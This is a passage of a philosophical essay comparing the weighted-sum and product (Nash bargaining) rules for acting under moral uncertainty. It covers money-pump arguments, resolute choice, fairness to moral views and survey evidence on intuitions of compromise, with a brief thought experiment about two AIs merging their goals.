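Garrabrant agrees that the conflict disappears when Alice and Bob can pass satisfaction to each other at a fixed rate. To see why, choose units in which the rate is one for one, and let $S$ be the total satisfaction that an option provides. The parties can divide $S$ however they like, and the product is highest when party $i$ gets $p_i S$. It then equals

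$$S \times \prod_i p_i^{p_i}$$

The second factor is the same for every option, so the option with the largest total wins, and the exponents affect only how the parties divide that total. Before the lottery is resolved, $S$ is an expected total, which averages over lotteries in the way independence requires. The couple would then prefer Boston as the fallback whether or not California was possible, because Boston gives the larger total.

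*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong post, argues that bargaining without payments wastes potential gains. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, Nash's solution gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to her and $500 million to him. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take all the tokens and give her $500 million, which leaves him no worse off. One reader objected that Alice would get the same amount if she could also exchange tokens for $10 million each, so her lower rate doesn't affect her share. The author replied that there is no surplus unless both agree, which makes their positions symmetrical.

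James's divisible budget already works like this. Money moves between the causes at a fixed rate, the total is always 100,000 dollars, and his credences determine the shares. But the total that the product rule maximizes here differs from his credence-weighted sum, and maximizing that sum would still send everything to poverty. The product and sum rules can therefore divide a budget differently even when the product rule's choice of total fits expected utility theory.

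The post also requires each party to have enough of the shared resource to pay for any move the other might want. If James spends his whole budget on one charity's building, he has nothing left for the other charity. If he takes the poverty job, he can compensate the animal view only out of his salary.

### A coin flip, then a single goal

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs that want to cooperate could build a third AI, give it all their assets, and have it maximize a weighted average of their utility functions. They would then avoid the continuing costs of trading with each other. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described a case where the AIs would refuse to merge this way.

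One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its item makes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a ruinous war or taking half the universe each. A merged AI that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue only the one more likely to succeed. If staples had a 95% chance and paperclips 94%, it would make only staples. The paperclip AI would foresee this and refuse to merge.

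A fair coin flip between the two goals gives the paperclip AI a 47% chance of success and the staple AI 47.5%. Whether they accept it depends on what they expect from a war. If each would win 30% of the time, both would be better off with any lottery that gave each goal at least a 32% chance of being chosen.

A weighted sum can't rank the flip above both sure goals. At best, it produces a tie, with a weight of about 0.503 on paperclips and 0.497 on staples. An AI with those weights would be just as willing to make only staples as to flip the coin, so the paperclip AI would have no reason to trust it. Dai concluded that decision theory had been developed for individuals, and that agents representing groups need a broader definition of rationality.

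A reader on LessWrong suggested a way to keep the old definition. The two AIs give up their power, flip a coin they both trust, and build an AI that maximizes only the winner's utility function. The new AI satisfies independence because it has one fixed goal. The original AIs satisfy it too, because each accepts the deal by comparing its own chances of success. The pair violates the axiom only if we treat them as one agent that prefers the lottery to either goal, rather than as two coherent agents who made a contract.

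This works less well when the parties disagree about facts. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe and can pay a dollar for each combination they try. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its guess, with an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and an expected value of 1.35, so it would try neither. If the merged AI flipped a coin to decide whose beliefs to adopt, it would try one guess. Before the flip, each original AI would put the chance of opening the safe at no more than a half, whereas if they stayed separate they would try both guesses.

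James also differs from the two AIs in that he is already one agent. He could draw lots once, with odds of 60 to 40, and follow the winning view for the rest of his life. His later choices might all fit one utility function, but James himself would have preferred the draw to either view's plan, so he would have violated independence. The AIs can also build a successor that has only the winning goal, whereas James would still have a credence of 0.6 in the poverty view if the animal view won his draw.

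## Whether breaking independence lets the agent be exploited

No utility function over final results can reproduce everything the product rule recommends, so an agent that follows the rule faces the usual objection to violating independence, which is that a trader could exploit the agent. The trader would offer trades that each look acceptable at the time but together lead to a worse result than one the agent could have had all along. Garrabrant rejected this objection in the case of Alice and Bob, but the rejection works only if the couple treats its plans in a particular way.

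### Two trades that leave the couple worse off

California gives Bob a satisfaction of 10 and Alice 2, Boston gives them 5 and 2, and Atlanta gives them 2 and 4. The chance of California is 80%. Suppose the couple has settled on Boston as the fallback, and a trader offers to change it to Atlanta. In exchange, each of them would lose 0.1 of satisfaction, whether or not the job offer comes.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
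|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news: California, otherwise Boston | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Before the news: California, otherwise Atlanta, having paid once | 8.3 | 2.3 | 19.09 |
| After California fails: Atlanta, having paid once | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.41 |
| After California fails: Boston, having paid twice | 4.8 | 1.8 | 8.64 |

The trade raises the product from 18 to 19.09, so they accept. If California then falls through, the trader offers to move them back to Boston for another 0.1 each. Boston now has the higher product, so they accept again.

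Both of them would have done better to refuse every trade. If the offer comes, they go to California with 9.9 and 1.9 instead of 10 and 2. If it doesn't, they live in Boston with 4.8 and 1.8 instead of 5 and 2.

An agent that added the couple's satisfactions with fixed weights could never accept both trades. It would accept the first only if it counted Alice's satisfaction more than 2.3 times as much as Bob's, and the second only if it counted hers less than 1.4 times as much.

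James could lose far more than this. Suppose he plans to give 60,000 dollars to poverty and 40,000 to animals, and a trader offers him a lottery instead, with a 60% chance of sending the whole budget to poverty and a 40% chance of sending it all to animals. The trader will add 100 dollars to whichever cause wins. The expected satisfactions are 60.06 and 40.04, slightly higher on both views, so James accepts. After the draw, one cause has everything and the product is 0. The trader then offers to restore the 60/40 division for 10,000 dollars. James accepts, because any division that leaves something for each cause has a product above 0.

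Whichever cause won the draw, poverty ends up with about 54,000 dollars and animals with about 36,000. The trader can then start again. If the fee is a tenth of the remaining budget each time, the two causes will have about 35,000 dollars between them after ten rounds.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

These losses arise when the agent recalculates the product at every step and ignores what it will do later. As the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* explains, the philosopher Edward McClennen contrasted this naive way of choosing with two others in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

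A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated Alice and Bob know they would pay to return to Boston if California fell through, so they treat accepting the first trade as accepting both. Accepting both gives them expected satisfactions of 8.88 and 1.88, with a product of 16.69. That is less than 18, so they refuse the first trade.

The trader gets nothing from them, but they miss out on the plan with a product of 19.09. Each of them would sacrifice up to about 0.1 of satisfaction, on top of the trader's price, for a contract that bound them to that plan by ruling out Boston.

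This willingness to pay makes sophisticated choosers exploitable too. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a sequence of trades that exploits them. In the couple's version, Atlanta is already their fallback, and they know that they can switch to Boston for free if California falls through. They would switch, because Boston's product is 10 and Atlanta's is 8. They therefore value their position at 18, although keeping Atlanta as the fallback would give a product of 20.16. A trader offers to make Atlanta final for 0.1 each. They accept, because that would give them 19.09. But they could have kept Atlanta without paying by declining to switch, so they end up worse off whether or not California falls through.

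*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to this kind of loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The post's author agreed and added a correction.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out. If Alice and Bob are resolute, then after the first trade they compare whole plans as they looked before the news about California. Keeping Atlanta has a product of 19.09 and returning to Boston has 16.69, so they keep Atlanta. They have each paid 0.1 for a plan that was worth more than that to them. In Gustafsson's sequence, they keep Atlanta and pay nothing.

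Keeping to the plan chosen at the start protects the agent in general. If another plan available then had a higher expected satisfaction on every view, it would also have a higher product, and the agent would have chosen it. This includes any plan that was certain to turn out better on every view, since its expected satisfaction would be higher on every view too. But keeping to the plan can be hard. If James accepts the lottery over his budget and the draw favors poverty, he has to leave the whole budget to poverty.

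Garrabrant answers the charge of exploitation with resolute choice, which he calls being "updateless." The trader's second offer fails because the couple still count the possible worlds in which Bob got the job, even after California falls through. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant also calls expected utility maximization a mistake, because every argument for it assumes that people stop caring about other possible worlds once they know which one they are in.

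An agent can keep to a plan without rejecting independence. An agent that adds moral views with fixed weights can also choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. It never has a reason to deviate, because the best plan still looks best at every later step.

### A loss without a trader

Alice and Bob could avoid traders, but chance can do the same damage. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for a theory about people's well-being. Prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them. In the ex ante version, society takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function $f$ that rises ever more slowly, and adds up the results:

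$$\sum_i f(E[v_i])$$

Gustafsson's article doesn't discuss moral uncertainty or the product rule, but extending its result to moral views is a short step. This formula becomes the logarithm of the product rule if $f$ is the logarithm, moral views replace people, and credences weight the terms.

Suppose James has equal credence in his two views, and a fair coin decides which choice he will face. After heads, he can have satisfactions of (1, 1) or (1.7, 0.5). After tails, he can have (1, 1) or (0.5, 1.7). Each unequal option has a weighted product of about 0.92, compared with 1 for (1, 1), so he takes (1, 1) either way. But before the toss, a plan to take the unequal option either way had an expected satisfaction of 1.1 on each view. By following the product rule at each choice, James therefore gets a lower expected satisfaction on both views than he could have had.

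These are the payoffs of the earlier coin toss, which the ex ante product accepts as a single gamble. But if James chooses after the coin lands, he faces no uncertainty, so the ex ante and ex post versions agree and he takes (1, 1).

The problem also arises with unequal credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, James would take (1, 1) over (1.45, 0.5) after heads and over (0.6, 1.6) after tails. The plan he rejects has expected satisfactions of about 1.03 and 1.05. Gustafsson proves that such cases exist for every function that rises ever more slowly, so replacing the logarithm with a square root wouldn't avoid the problem.

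Sophistication doesn't help either, because James has nothing to refuse before the coin lands. If he were offered the chance to commit himself beforehand, he would give up almost 0.1 of satisfaction from each view to take it. One might object that the better plan isn't open to him, since he knows he wouldn't carry it out. Gustafsson replies that only James's way of choosing stops him, and that the argument is meant to test that way of choosing.

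### When the news is about morality

New moral arguments can replace the coin in the sequential argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, applies this argument to moral theories themselves. One target is the policy of following whichever theory has the highest credence.

Suppose a person is evenly divided between two theories and will soon read an argument that raises her credence in one of them to 0.6. If it favours the first theory, she will choose between options that score (5, 1) and (4, 4) on the two theories. If it favours the second, she will choose between (1, 5) and (4, 4). If she follows whichever theory she then finds more likely, she will choose (5, 1) in the first case and (1, 5) in the second. If the first theory is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so her expected score on that theory is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 =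 3.4$. Her expected score on the second theory, if that one is correct, is also 3.4, whereas choosing (4, 4) in both cases would have given her 4 on either theory.

Gustafsson shows that some versions of the weighted sum fail in the same way. If the agent rescales each theory's scores to have the same range or variance across the available options, she also takes the 5 and the 1. She avoids the problem if she adds the scores using a fixed exchange rate. So a defender of the weighted sum can use this argument against the product rule only if the exchange rate doesn't depend on the available options.

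The product rule passes this test if the zero points are at 0, since $5^{0.6} \times 1^{0.4} \approx 2.6$ is less than 4. But it fails a similar one. Suppose James is evenly divided between his views and expects to read an argument that will raise his credence in one of them to 0.6. If he waits and then applies the rule, he will give 60,000 dollars to the favoured cause and 40,000 to the other. If the poverty view is correct, the expected donation to poverty relief is then $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 52$ thousand dollars. If he instead planned to give everything to the favoured cause, it would be 60 thousand. The same is true of the expected donation to animals if the animal view is correct.

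Gustafsson objects that resolute versions of such rules ignore moral evidence that arrives after the agent has adopted a plan. This isn't quite true of a resolute James. His best plan at the start is to give everything to whichever cause the new argument favours, so he responds to the argument more strongly than if he had recalculated after hearing it. His exponents stay at one half, but his actions depend on what he learns. The objection is stronger for arguments he couldn't have anticipated, because his plan doesn't cover them.

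### The price of keeping to the plan

In this example, a resolute James does what the weighted sum would recommend. That is no accident. Let $u_i$ be the expected satisfactions of the plan he adopts, and $v_i$ those of any other plan. If he can also choose lotteries over plans, the inequality behind the product rule's guarantee implies that the adopted plan maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{u_i}\, v_i$$

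with the $u_i$ held fixed. Expected satisfactions add up across the branches of a plan, so the plan also maximizes this sum within each branch that chance might lead to. After the start, the resolute agent therefore acts just like an agent that adds with fixed weights. For Alice and Bob, this is where the earlier weighting of 3.5 to 1 in Alice's favour comes from: it is 8.4 divided by 2.4.

Gustafsson's main objections to resolute prioritarianism concern where these weights come from and what they make the agent do. An agent who judges plans from some starting point needs a reason for choosing that point. The first event in a diagram of the decision is only where someone chose to begin drawing. Starting the diagram earlier could change which plan the agent should choose, and under the product rule it would change the weights.

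Any starting point protects the agent from exploitation, provided the agent doesn't move it. The weighted sum's exchange rate may be just as hard to justify, but it is supposed to measure how much is at stake on each view. The resolute agent's weights also depend on luck, because a view whose prospects looked good at the start counts for less from then on.

One could make the starting point less arbitrary by using the first choice the agent ever faced. Gustafsson replies with a two-person version of his coin case. Alice chooses after heads and Bob after tails, each for the first time. Each person's starting point therefore comes after the coin has landed, so each takes (1, 1), and together they follow the worse plan.

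Agents who maximize a weighted sum can also end up with a worse result if their weights differ. Suppose James, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, chooses after heads between (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.3), and a donor with the opposite credences chooses after tails between (1, 1) and (0.3, 1.5). Each donor takes the unequal option because its weighted sum is 1.02, so the expected satisfaction on each view is 0.9 instead of 1. These donors disagree about ethics, whereas the two people in Gustafsson's case get a worse result even though they apply the same theory with the same weights. The natural remedy for Gustafsson's pair is to adopt a common starting point and act as if they had agreed on a plan.

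Everyone would share a starting point at the beginning of time. Gustafsson objects that people who might never have existed may have no expected well-being from that point. This problem doesn't arise for moral views, because a view can rank possible histories whether or not anyone exists to hold it. But James had no credences at the beginning of time, so he would need those an ideal reasoner would have before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on credences from the past.

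Gustafsson's other main objection is that a resolute agent can favour the view that is already doing better even after it knows how chance turned out, although the reason for multiplying was to give priority to the less satisfied view. After heads, a resolute James knows exactly what each option gives each view, and he still chooses (1.7, 0.5) over (1, 1).

A defender can reply that the priority applies to prospects at the start, when neither view was ahead. Gustafsson sees no reason why those prospects should matter to someone who already knows how the coin landed.

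Bradley and Stefánsson offer a reason to respect the result of a coin toss in cases that involve people. Suppose an official can give a good to one person outright or, at a small cost, toss a coin between two others. After the toss, the efficient choice is to give the good to the first person after all, so an official who foresaw doing that would never toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people successfully use coin tosses to be fair all the time. They value chances in themselves, so they think that ignoring the result would take a benefit away from the other two people. This gives the official a reason to respect the result even after the coin has landed. They see this as an instance of what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice, which combines sophistication with resoluteness.

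This reply works for the coin in Gustafsson's case if Alice and Bob are people who value their chances. It is harder to apply to James, because an unrealized chance of a grant doesn't help animals.

### Whether only the future matters

The dispute over resolute choice is part of a much older one about whether a rational choice can depend on things that can no longer happen. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if people carry out their plans and their choices depend only on what can still happen. A resolute agent carries out its plans but lets its choices depend on what can no longer happen. *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that satisfying independence is sufficient but not necessary to avoid exploitation.

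Gustafsson defends the second assumption, which he calls decision-tree separability. His argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* also requires the principle that a set of preferences is irrational everywhere if it would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation. James therefore can't defend the product rule by saying he is unlikely to meet a trader.

Weakening the independence axiom wouldn't help the couple either. Some versions of it are easier to defend than others, as Gustafsson explains in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. The weakest version in *Money-Pump Arguments* forbids only an outright reversal, such as preferring Boston to Atlanta but preferring Atlanta as the fallback, and the couple violates even that version. Gustafsson's argument against such a reversal doesn't require completeness or transitivity.

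Resolute choice is the obvious way to avoid exploitation, so Gustafsson considers several accounts of it. If a resolute agent follows its plan against its own preferences, it seems irrational. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it gives up the preferences it was meant to defend. If adopting the plan makes it unable to do anything else, it had a way to bind itself that wasn't among the original options, and a trader could charge for that. If it values keeping to its plans, Gustafsson asks why anyone should care about a past decision when the reasons for it no longer apply. Refusing a trade only because one could once have had something better looks like the sunk-cost fallacy.

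Thornley raised the first two of these objections, and *On The Independence Axiom* replies that they assume the agent's real preferences are about what can still happen. An agent that cares about the whole course of events can prefer the same policy at every stage, so it never has to act against its preferences or change them. Garrabrant's couple fits this description, since they would choose Atlanta even if they had never made a plan.

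This makes the position consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone should have such preferences. Another reader of the post argued that an agent that violates the second assumption passes up a choice available now that would serve its preferences better. This objection begs the question against someone who cares about what might have been. But it is fair against someone who only wants to avoid exploitation, since that person could also do so by satisfying independence.

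Machina and McClennen deny that only the future matters. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, think fairness is a convincing example. A random device offers a player either all of a pie or none of it, with equal probability, and a passive second player would get the rest. The first player can accept or reject the division, and if she rejects it, neither player gets anything. If she draws nothing, she may still accept because she had a fair chance of getting everything. Someone who judged only the final division might reject it as unfair.

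Trautmann and Wakker conclude that people who value fair procedures must either let past chances affect their choices or fail to carry out some of their plans. They think failing to carry out plans is more common. People tend to judge the procedure before the draw and the result after it, as when a child agrees to a coin toss and then protests on losing. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organizations can help by committing their members to a procedure in advance. James could commit himself in a similar way by signing his money over before a draw.

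Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones that are worse than another available strategy) unless its behaviour can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't describe what happens to agents that violate its axioms. To show that violating them leads to a loss, an argument needs further premises, such as Gustafsson's separability.

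The resolute couple is a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Their choices don't maximize the expectation of any utility function over final results, but no plan available to them at the start was better for both. Thornley's argument still gives little support to people who break independence, because he is sympathetic to Gustafsson's case against resolute choice. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts holds that these arguments don't show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, but do suggest some pressure in that direction.

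### When a product-rule agent is exploitable

A trader can't exploit an agent that makes a single choice and never revisits it. The risk arises when an agent gives weight to views that disagree, learns something, and then has to choose again.

Even a naive agent is safe in that position if its credences stay the same, it can always move satisfaction between its views at the same rate, and no trade stops it from doing so. Suppose chance will decide whether James has 50,000 or 150,000 dollars to give. If he waits and then splits the money 60/40, the expected amounts are 60,000 and 40,000 dollars, and no plan made beforehand has a higher product. He becomes exploitable when he accepts a lottery that he can't undo for free. Even without a trader, he can lose if chance changes the rate, as it did when the foundation doubled gifts to one cause.

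A sophisticated agent can refuse trades that it would later regret. But it can still be exploited by anyone who can sell it a commitment, and in cases like Gustafsson's coin, where a chance event happens before the agent's first choice.

A resolute agent is safe from exploitation from its starting point onwards, but only if it remembers what it expected at the start. Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose between Atlanta and Boston but have forgotten how likely the California job was. Their plan was Atlanta if the chance was 80% and Boston if it was 10%. They can't work out which city to choose by considering only what could still happen, and a trader who remembers the odds could sell them the wrong one.

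## Whether moral views can claim fair treatment

A resolute James keeps giving weight to the chances a moral view had at the start, even after those chances have gone. Fairness could explain why he should, but only if a moral view can be treated unfairly. In Diamond's example, two patients each needed a kidney, and a patient whom the doctors pass over has something to complain about. James's views, however, are hypotheses about what matters. They have no interests of their own, and since they contradict each other, at most one is true.

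*Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for the philosopher John Broome, fairness concerns how to treat people's claims to some good, and equal claims call for equal treatment. On this account, the fairness defence of the product rule works only if somebody has a claim.

### Who might have a claim

One answer is that moral views are hypotheses, and James owes nothing to a hypothesis. If the animal view is correct, he owes something to hens, and if the poverty view is correct instead, he owes something to poor people. Similarly, a doctor who is 60% sure that an infection is bacterial and 40% sure that it is viral doesn't divide the treatment to be fair to the two diagnoses. She chooses whatever gives the patient the best prospects.

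A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues makes the difficulty vivid. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man named George in front of it, which will kill him. You have a credence of 0.1 in a view that tells you to push him, and 0.9 in a view that forbids it because he has a right not to be harmed. If both views rank lotteries by expected satisfaction and their zero points are their worst results, the product rule scores pushing George at 0 and leaving him alone at 0. The best option is a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him, which scores

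$$0.1^{0.1} \times 0.9^{0.9} \approx 0.72$$

So George faces a one-in-ten chance of death for the sake of fairness to a view you think is probably false. It is much easier to see how this could wrong George than how leaving him alone could wrong the view.

Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about such lotteries, with one of the three finding randomizing plausible in this case and another finding it wildly unattractive. They suggest that you could instead do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which means not pushing George. That protects him, but it gives up the idea that a small credence entitles a view to a small chance of being acted on.

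Perhaps James owes a fair compromise to the parts of himself. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to being pulled in different directions by different parts of oneself, such as a utilitarian part and a Kantian part. He offers this as a metaphor, but thinks it captures how it feels to be morally unsure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe a conflict between internal parts of the agent, though they call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical".

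The metaphor fits less well when time passes. Lloyd's own theory gives each moral view a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources and can sign contracts about future choices. In one of his examples, the agent has a 20% chance of receiving 100 units of a resource, and two representatives agree in advance to spend about 75 of them on one good and 25 on another. If the resource arrives, Lloyd thinks the agent should set that contract aside and follow the one the representatives would have signed if they had known the resource was coming, which divides it about 55 to 45. He thinks no view should benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance, and he would also reduce a view's rights under a contract if the agent had since lost confidence in that view.

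Between people, this would be a breach of contract. A homeowner whose insured house burns down is entitled to the payout, even though the insurer would not have sold the policy had it known the house would burn down. Even Lloyd, who takes the parts of the self more seriously than most, gives them weaker claims than people have.

His policy would also remove the product rule's protection against exploitation. Suppose James planned on the vaccination job, with the animal charity as his fallback, and the job fell through. If he then asked what his views would have agreed to had they always known this, he would switch to the poverty charity, and a trader can charge for that kind of reversal. A defender of the product rule who relies on resolute choice therefore needs views to have lasting claims, as people do after making a deal.

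Another possibility is that James owes the compromise to the people who hold the views. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) compares theories of individual moral uncertainty with public reason liberalism, which holds that governments should justify their decisions to citizens who reasonably disagree about morality. People can certainly have claims, but if fairness to them is the reason for multiplying, James's credences are the wrong exponents. If nine in ten of his fellow citizens hold the poverty view, its exponent should be about 0.9, even though his credence in it is 0.6. The argument also suits a government spending public money better than a donor spending his own, since it isn't obvious that his fellow citizens have any claim on his gifts.

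Philosophers have argued about whether moral theories deserve equal treatment. Ted Lockhart (2000) proposed a "principle of equity among moral theories", which gives every theory the same range of scores in each choice. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that this treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, adds that the principle is arbitrary.

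The product rule is open to a similar complaint. When two views disagree about two options and each view's zero point is its worst result, the best mixture depends only on the credences, however much is at stake on either view. A citizen who barely cares about an election rightly gets the same vote as one whose livelihood depends on it, because they are equals as citizens, but moral views have no comparable standing.

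### Decision under risk or social choice

Two analogies underlie this dispute. Moral uncertainty may be like factual risk, in which case James should look for the best gamble, or like a group decision, in which case he should look for the best compromise. MacAskill defends the weighted sum by the first analogy, but Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a 2016 article in which he also uses the second, describing both social choice and moral uncertainty as problems of finding the best compromise.

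Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, had already doubted that one could simply plug moral uncertainty into expected utility theory, since on many moral theories one should not always maximize expected utility. Kaczmarek and colleagues add further objections to the analogy with risk. Moral theories may share no common unit, whereas a gambler can measure every result in dollars and a football coach can measure every play in points. One theory may classify actions only as permitted or forbidden, while another may rank outcomes only as better or worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that a rule for moral uncertainty should be designed to find good compromises. They count it against the analogy that it leads to the weighted sum, which rarely recommends splitting donations in proportion to credence.

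The lack of a common unit is a serious problem for the weighted sum, but it isn't a reason to compromise, because James could also avoid the problem by following whichever view he finds most likely. The other two points start from the intuition that compromise is right, so they give someone who doesn't share it little reason to compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that the disanalogies are not a decisive objection to the weighted sum, and they want only to show that an alternative is worth considering.

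Lloyd objects instead that how to handle factual risk is itself a moral question. Suppose James is unsure whether morality requires people to be neutral about risk or especially cautious. If he must treat moral uncertainty the way he treats factual uncertainty, he will also be unsure whether to be neutral or cautious in weighing his moral views. He will then be unsure whether to handle that doubt neutrally or cautiously, and so on without end. Lloyd avoids this regress by dropping the requirement to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, which lets James be certain about how to handle moral uncertainty while he remains unsure about how to handle factual risk. But probably few people have that certainty. Someone who has weighed the arguments for adding and for multiplying may reasonably be unsure which is right, and then the regress begins again.

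Lloyd supports the second analogy by pointing out that moral uncertainty, like many social conflicts, is partly a problem of scarcity. If James had unlimited money, he could fund both causes fully. Similarly, if organs were plentiful, utilitarians and their opponents would agree that a surgeon shouldn't kill one patient to save five others with the organs. But scarcity also makes factual uncertainty difficult, since an investor with unlimited money wouldn't have to choose between stocks and bonds.

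Even if moral uncertainty is like social choice, James needs a further argument for multiplying, because Harsanyi's theorem is a result about social choice and it supports adding. James also has to side with Diamond against Harsanyi, and Diamond's argument appeals to what a society owes to patients.

### Splitting the money or drawing lots for it

Another objection to the product rule concerns the kind of compromise it recommends. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget 60/40 would be just as happy with a lottery for the whole budget at 60/40 odds.

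Their example with two states of the world, in which the ex ante product favours option *a* over option *b*, shows why. Whichever option James chooses and whichever state occurs, one view ends up with 2 and the other with 1. Option *a* is more even only in expectation, because chance decides which view gets the 2, whereas option *b* always gives it to the same view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that option *a* is in a sense morally safer, but they argue that this kind of safety is not worth wanting.

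The ex post product avoids the objection. It ranks those two options equally, and it separates James's split from the draw:

| | Possible results for poverty and animals | Ex ante product | Ex post product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 60 and 40 for certain | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Draw | 60% chance of 100 and 0, otherwise 0 and 100 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Double or nothing | 50% chance of 120 and 80, otherwise 0 and 0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

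The last row is a gamble in which both causes win or lose together. It ranks equal to the split on each view, so it creates no conflict between the views, and both versions of the rule also rank the two options equally. The weighted sum scores all three options at 52. Only the draw is certain to leave one cause with nothing, and only the ex post product gives it a lower score for that.

The ex post product has two serious drawbacks. It sometimes rejects an option that is better in expectation on every view, and it gives no support to fair lotteries, such as the one between James's two buildings. A defender who uses it to explain why people prefer to split therefore can't also use it to justify Diamond's coin toss.

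James could try to have both by ranking options by the ex ante product and using the ex post product only to break ties. He would then split a divisible budget and still draw lots for the buildings. But if someone offered to add one dollar to whichever cause won the draw, the draw would have the higher ex ante product, and James would have to stake the whole budget on it.

Lloyd says he isn't sure that he shares the intuition that the draw is objectionable. Under his theory, when resources come in indivisible units, each unit is allocated by a separate draw. If James had to make ten grants of 10,000 dollars each and drew lots for every one, the chance of one cause getting everything would be only 0.6%. With 100 grants of 1,000 dollars, poverty's share would fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. Many small draws therefore come close to a split, which may be why they seem more acceptable.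 The ex ante product can't explain the difference, because it ranks a single draw, ten draws, 100 draws and an outright split as equally good.

The objection also applies when the claimants are people. Suppose two patients need the same medicine, and half a dose does each of them half as much good as a full one. Most people would presumably share the medicine rather than toss a coin, but with equal weights the ex ante product treats both options as equally good. Tossing a coin seems fair mainly when the good can't be divided. So even if moral views had the same claims as people, the rule would leave out part of what people mean by fairness.

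### Hedging without a common scale

Someone who hedges morally gives up some of what the most likely view recommends to avoid doing very badly if another view is correct. *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. It suggests that these rules fail because they falsely assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

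If this diagnosis is right, it undermines the weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate. It also affects methods that equalize range or variance, if the resulting scale is meant to measure what is at stake on each view. Someone who treats that scale as a convention can keep the method, but must explain why the convention should guide choices.

Neither version of the product rule needs a common unit, but both compare proportional gains. With James's credences, raising the poverty view's satisfaction by 1% counts as much as raising the animal view's by about 1.5%. These percentages depend on where the zero points are, so the rule relies on different information from the kind Nissan-Rozen rejects.

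This supports the product rule more than it supports the fairness defence. If nobody can say which view has more at stake, James would naturally weigh the views by credence alone. The result would look even-handed only because he had nothing else to go on, and he could weigh them this way without owing them anything. Like the product rule, following the most likely view doesn't require a common unit.

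### What people judge to be a good compromise

Most of this debate rests on philosophers' intuitions about single cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked a larger group of people to choose between the results of the sum and the product. They recruited American adults through the online platform Mechanical Turk and admitted only the 646 of 3,239 who passed a test on reading charts.

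Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals, each with different benefits for three groups of equal size. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lower the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives. Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum of benefits covered the largest area, some saw three-dimensional boxes in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume, and others saw both charts or neither. Participants choosing at random would pick each proposal a third of the time.

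| Chart shown | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Each percentage in the first two columns is based on 216 responses, and each in the last column on 132. Even participants who saw the chart designed to display the sum chose the product's option about six times as often as the sum's. Without a chart, people chose the option favoured by both rules only 42% of the time, which suggests that many found the numbers alone hard to use.

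The scenarios behind these figures cover a narrow range of cases, since every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. With these values, the sum and the product have different winners only when one proposal gives 51 to every group and another gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. The equal proposal then loses on the sum, by 153 to 203, but wins on the product, by 132,651 to 10,201. Anyone who prefers equal shares, or who looks only at the worst-off group, would also choose the equal proposal.

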